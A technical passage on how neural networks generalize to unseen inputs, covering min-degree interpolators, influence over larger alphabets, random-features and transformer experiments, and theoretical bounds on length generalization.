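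Transformers with long inputs should therefore be practically unable to learn FIRST, the function that returns the first bit. Flipping that bit always changes the output, so no string has sensitivity zero. But FIRST has degree 1, and it is the min-degree interpolator of x₁x₂ when x₂ is frozen. Transformers learned such single-bit functions without trouble on 16 bits. If the prediction holds, low degree will not be enough to make a function learnable on much longer inputs, and a network may fail even on the seen strings.

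The loss may also matter. The formulas rely on a perfect fit fixing the network's output on every seen string, as it does under the squared loss. Many classifiers instead use a loss that keeps falling as the output moves further in the right direction. Fitting the seen strings then fixes only the sign of the output on them, and the equations for the sums of coefficients no longer hold. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the squared loss to be critical, but they used it in all their experiments.

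They also trained every network from scratch. A pretrained language model's training data probably included parity, majority and multiplication, so leaving strings out of its later training doesn't guarantee that it was never trained on them. The journal version cites Anil and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned large language models on parity and found that these models also did poorly on inputs longer than those in training.

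*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, without further training. Each prompt contained strings with labels that fitted two rules. One rule returned the first bit, and the other took the majority of three other bits. The model then had to label a string on which the rules disagree. Across 50 prompts, its answers matched the one-bit rule. The set-up resembles GOTU with every string on which the rules differ withheld. The one-bit rule is the min-degree interpolator of the remaining strings, but it also has the shorter description, so the result is consistent with a preference for either low degree or short descriptions.

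*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports an apparently contrary finding, but its training data gave indirect evidence about the missing pattern, which a training set in GOTU never provides. A transformer learned a rule that computes a new bit from three neighbouring ones, and the training data never directly showed the answer for one of the eight possible patterns. The network scored 63.1% when trained on only a single step. It scored 96.7% when it also had to predict the result of a further step and the error signal could pass back through its intermediate predictions. A separate calculation confirmed that two steps contain enough information to determine the hidden answer in every case.

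## Symbols with more than two values and inputs that grow in dimension

The training data is still ambiguous when symbols take more than two values, as digits and letters do. If a symbol x_k always equals a in training, (x_k − a)Δ(x) replaces the earlier (1 − x_k)Δ(x). But with these larger alphabets, the test error of a learner that ignores x_k equals the influence only on average, and some models lose their preference for low degree.

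### The influence of a symbol

Let each symbol take q equally likely values, independently of the others. *Product Space Models of Correlation* (2015) defines the influence of x_k as the average variance of f when every other symbol is fixed at a random value:

Inf_k(f) = E[Var(f | all symbols except x_k)].

For a bit, f switches between A + B and A − B. These two values have variance B², so the definition agrees with the earlier one. In sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each input of a model contributes to the variation in its output, the same quantity is called the unnormalized total Sobol index. Dividing it by the variance of f gives the usual index.

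Suppose x_k always equals a in training, and the learner ignores it. Write f_a for the target with a in place of x_k, and m for the average of the target over x_k with the other symbols fixed. The mean squared distance from f_a to the target is the variance around m plus the squared distance from f_a to m, so

half-square error over all inputs = ½[Inf_k(f) + E(f_a − m)²].

The second term depends on a, but its average over all values of a is again the influence, so the average error is ½[Inf_k + Inf_k] = Inf_k. The simplest example is f(x) = x, where x is a single symbol that can be 0, 1 or 2.

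| Value in training | Squared errors at 0, 1 and 2 | Half-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 4 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 0 | 5/6 |

The average error is 2/3, which is the variance of x. Freezing the symbol at its middle value gives the smallest error because a learner that always outputs 1 is never off by more than 1.

When a single bit is equally likely to take either value at test time, the two possible outputs are equally far from their average, so training on either value alone gives the same error. If the bit is +1 with probability 0.9, a learner trained only on −1 will usually do worse than one trained only on +1.

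For a symbol with q equally likely values, the error lies between ½ and q/2 times the influence. Setting q = 2^k gives the earlier limits for k frozen bits, since k bits together act as one symbol with 2^k values. Suppose the target is +1 when a decimal digit is 0 and −1 otherwise, so that the digit's influence is 0.36. If the digit is always 0 in training, the learner is wrong for the nine other digits and its error is 1.8, which is the upper limit. If the digit is always 7, the learner is wrong only for 0 and its error is 0.2.

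*Decision trees and influences of variables over product probability spaces* also considers another kind of influence, the probability that some change to x_k would change the output. In the digit example this is 1, because some change of digit always changes the output. The test error depends on how often and by how much changing the symbol changes the output, which this influence does not measure.

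### Random features and the cost of a constant

The error formula assumes that the learner ignores the frozen symbol. Pushkin and colleagues examined when this holds for random features models. These models output a weighted sum of features σ(w·x + b), where w and b are random and σ is an activation function. As before, training the sum's coefficients from zero gives the smallest-norm solution that fits the data.

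Pushkin and colleagues study what they call the small-feature regime, where the number of inputs n is fixed and the variance ε of the random weights shrinks to zero. The degree-j part of a feature is then roughly proportional to ε^(j/2), so a degree-j term of ordinary size needs coefficients with a squared norm of about 1/ε^j. As ε shrinks, this norm grows faster for higher-degree terms, so the model approaches an interpolator of the lowest possible degree. They proved this convergence for arbitrary real inputs and polynomial targets, assuming enough features and a polynomial σ with no missing powers.

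The theorem concerns only the highest degree, so several functions can satisfy it. In one experiment, the target was x₂² + x₂ + 1 and x₁ was always 1 in training. The learned function had degree 2 but depended on x₁. The formula for ignoring a frozen symbol may not apply to such a function, even though the function has the lowest possible degree.

In the sparse regime, the random weights have variance 1/n, and n grows while the target depends on a fixed number of inputs. Abbe and colleagues had proved the preference for low degree in this regime for bits. Pushkin and colleagues found a counterexample for inputs with three or more values. The target is the constant 1, x₁ is always 1 in training, and σ(z) = (1 + z)². The model should learn the constant 1 if it prefers low degree, but it approaches

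3/5 + (2/5)x₁.

Expanding the square shows why. Each feature contains a constant (1 + b)² and a term w_i²x_i² for every input. With ±1 bits, x_i² = 1, so these terms add to the constant. With other inputs they vary, and the model has to cancel them. The sum of the w_i² is close to 1 in every feature, so the constant and the squares occur in nearly the same proportion in each one. The model can separate them only by using small differences between features, which requires large coefficients.

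As a result, a constant c₀ adds about c₀²n/6 to the squared norm, and a term c₁x₁ adds about c₁²n/4. Both contributions grow at the same rate, so the model includes both terms. Minimizing their sum subject to c₀ + c₁ = 1 gives c₀ = 3/5 and c₁ = 2/5. With bits, the constant's contribution stays bounded as n grows, so the x₁ term disappears.

If x₁ can take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 at test time, this function has a half-square error of 0.24 over all inputs. x₁ has an influence of 0 on a constant target, so ignoring it would have given no error.

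The next table gives the coefficient of x₁ in trained models with 15 inputs and 1,024 features. In the lowest-degree answer, this coefficient is 0.

| Activation | Small-feature regime | Sparse regime |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.001 | 0.374 |
| ReLU | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| ReLU minus 1 | −0.001 | 0.217 |
| Softplus (a smooth ReLU) | −0.001 | 0.208 |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) | −0.001 | 0.007 |

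Pushkin and colleagues suspect that ReLU fails in the small-feature regime because it is 0 at z = 0, which breaks a condition of their theorem. A more direct explanation for why the two ReLU figures agree is that multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Shrinking all the random weights therefore only rescales the features, and the smallest-norm solution is the same function in both regimes. Subtracting 1 removes this scaling property.

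The failure can be larger with other activations. With (1 + z)⁴, the model fitted the constant target with a quadratic function. But the sparse regime doesn't always lead to a high-degree function. When the target was x₁x₂ and at least one of the two factors was 1 in every training example, all four activations tested gave functions close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, with a coefficient of at most about 0.04 on x₁x₂.

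### Symbols as points on a circle

Pushkin and colleagues proved that the preference for low degree reappears in the sparse regime if the q symbols are represented by the qth roots of unity, which are q equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. For q = 2 they are +1 and −1, and for q = 4 they are 1, i, −1 and −i.

This works because rotating x_k by one step and its random weight by the same angle leaves every feature unchanged, and the rotated weight is as likely as the original. This symmetry makes the coefficients of different monomials uncorrelated across features, so the model can build a constant without having to cancel squares. Each extra degree then multiplies the penalty on a term by about n. With real-valued inputs, the only such symmetry is a change of sign, which separates odd powers of x_k from even ones but does not separate x_k² from a constant.

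When one symbol is frozen, the lowest-degree interpolator in this encoding is the frozen function, so the error formula applies again. But the encoding changes which functions have low degree. Multiplying two points on the circle adds their angles, so x₁x₂ represents addition modulo q. Subtraction modulo q is x₁x₂^(q−1), which has degree q. For decimal digits, addition has degree 2 and subtraction has degree 10, although relabelling the second digit turns one into the other.

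### What a transformer learned instead

Pushkin and colleagues also trained a 12-layer transformer on 15 symbols. With the constant target and x₁ always equal to 1, it learned the constant and ignored x₁. They then used the target x₁x₂, with symbols −1, 0 and 1, and again made at least one factor equal to 1 in every training input. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the learned coefficients settled close to those of

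½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

This has degree 4, whereas x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the same data with degree 1. But the degree-4 formula is simpler than it looks, because on these symbols it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. If one of them is 1, the smaller is the other, which is also their product.

| Withheld pair | Product | Smaller of the two | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
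| (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| GOTU error | — | 1.5 | 6.25 |

A preference for low degree therefore predicts the wrong function here, and an error four times too large. Integer encoding can't be the whole reason, because this transformer looks up a learned vector for each symbol, so its input layer has no access to the numerical values −1, 0 and 1. The result is consistent with a preference for short rules or for outputs within the range of the training labels, and we can't tell which from one experiment.

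At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but x₁x₂ seemed likely to end up with the largest coefficient. Abbe and colleagues had found the low-degree answer for bits at this learning rate, but they stopped training once the loss was low. Pushkin and colleagues point out that longer training might weaken the preference for low degree, which would explain part of the difference.

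Ma and colleagues also tried their attention mask on decimal digits, training transformers on a random 3% of all products of two three-digit numbers. Accuracy on the other products was 77.5% with a mask that linked the relevant digits and 6.5% without one. The experiment shows that the mask reduces the amount of data needed, but it doesn't test GOTU, because the training products were sampled at random.

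### Longer inputs as extra dimensions

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* notes that a string's length is a poor measure of a problem's size. For example, 1 + 1234 is a shorter string than 123 + 123 but requires adding more columns. The paper therefore represents each addition as a list of digit pairs, one per column, and measures size by the number of pairs. Training inputs come from a lower-dimensional space and test inputs from a larger space that contains it. A learner succeeds if its expected test error is below a chosen limit.

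For bits, this is the earlier case in which every bit after position N₀ is frozen at +1. The min-degree interpolator is then the frozen function, so it differs from any target that depends on any of those bits. If the target is the product of 20 bits and N₀ = 10, the interpolator is the product of the first ten bits and is wrong on half of the cube.

The paper's remedy is to change which functions count as simple. Suppose the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ is always 1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is 4x₁ + 3. But if the model receives only the combination z = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the only function c₀ + c₁z that fits the data is 5z, which equals the target. The published example also uses a second, perpendicular combination, which restores all the information in the input and makes the result 4x₁ + 3 again. Choosing z requires knowing the ratio between the two weights in advance.

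Position embeddings can supply more general prior knowledge. The paper analyses a simplified attention model in which the last −1 in the string, at position p, marks the string's length. The output is a weighted sum of the bits up to p, with weights that depend only on positions. With absolute embeddings, each position has its own learned vector, and training never changes the vectors for positions after N₀. If those vectors start close to zero, the output is close to zero on every withheld string.

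With relative embeddings, a weight depends only on the distance between a bit and position p, so the model can reuse weights learned from short strings on long ones. If N₀ = 10, training covers distances from 0 to 9. If the target is also a function of this kind, the model extrapolates correctly exactly when the target uses no distance greater than 9. Otherwise, it does not extrapolate correctly.

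In real strings, the distance between matching digits changes with the lengths of the numbers. To handle this, the paper proposes RPE-Square, an embedding that compares distances from markers such as the plus and equals signs. On a copying task with training lengths of 1 to 5, it generalized to lengths 6 to 10, while ordinary relative embeddings did not. On addition problems, a model trained on numbers of up to four digits became nearly perfect on five-digit numbers after 200,000 steps. Because this test added only one digit, the result is weak evidence about much longer numbers.

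### How long the training inputs must be

As long as some bits remain frozen, a learner that prefers low-degree functions never recovers a dependence on those bits, however large N₀ is. Longer training inputs can be enough if one rule with a finite description covers inputs of every length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies a learner that picks the least complex rule consistent with all the training inputs. For rules up to a given complexity, this learner is right on all longer inputs once the training inputs reach a threshold length. Below the threshold, two different rules fit the same data, so no learner can be right about both. Finding the least complex rule is computationally intractable in general.

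*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) bounds the necessary training length for one- and two-layer transformers. The bound grows with the size of the transformer's parameters, the number of symbols in the alphabet and the precision required, among other things. The argument is that a transformer handles a long string correctly if some shorter training string leads to nearly the same computation.

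Such thresholds apply only to data that arrive in order of length. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, let the seen region grow in any order and require the learner to identify the target on an infinite set of inputs. They prove that no training level works for every order if the class contains more than two possible targets. For targets with two output values, this is because at least two of any three targets agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If those inputs come first, the learner can receive any number of labels without being able to tell the pair apart.

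Training on short inputs may not find a solution that extrapolates, even when the model can represent one. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) reports such cases for attention based on positions and calls this a selection gap. The paper fits position weights to short inputs and uses them to predict a model's score on longer ones. The predicted score can be too high. In one case it was 0.80 at length 30, but the trained model had learned a different solution and scored 0.13.
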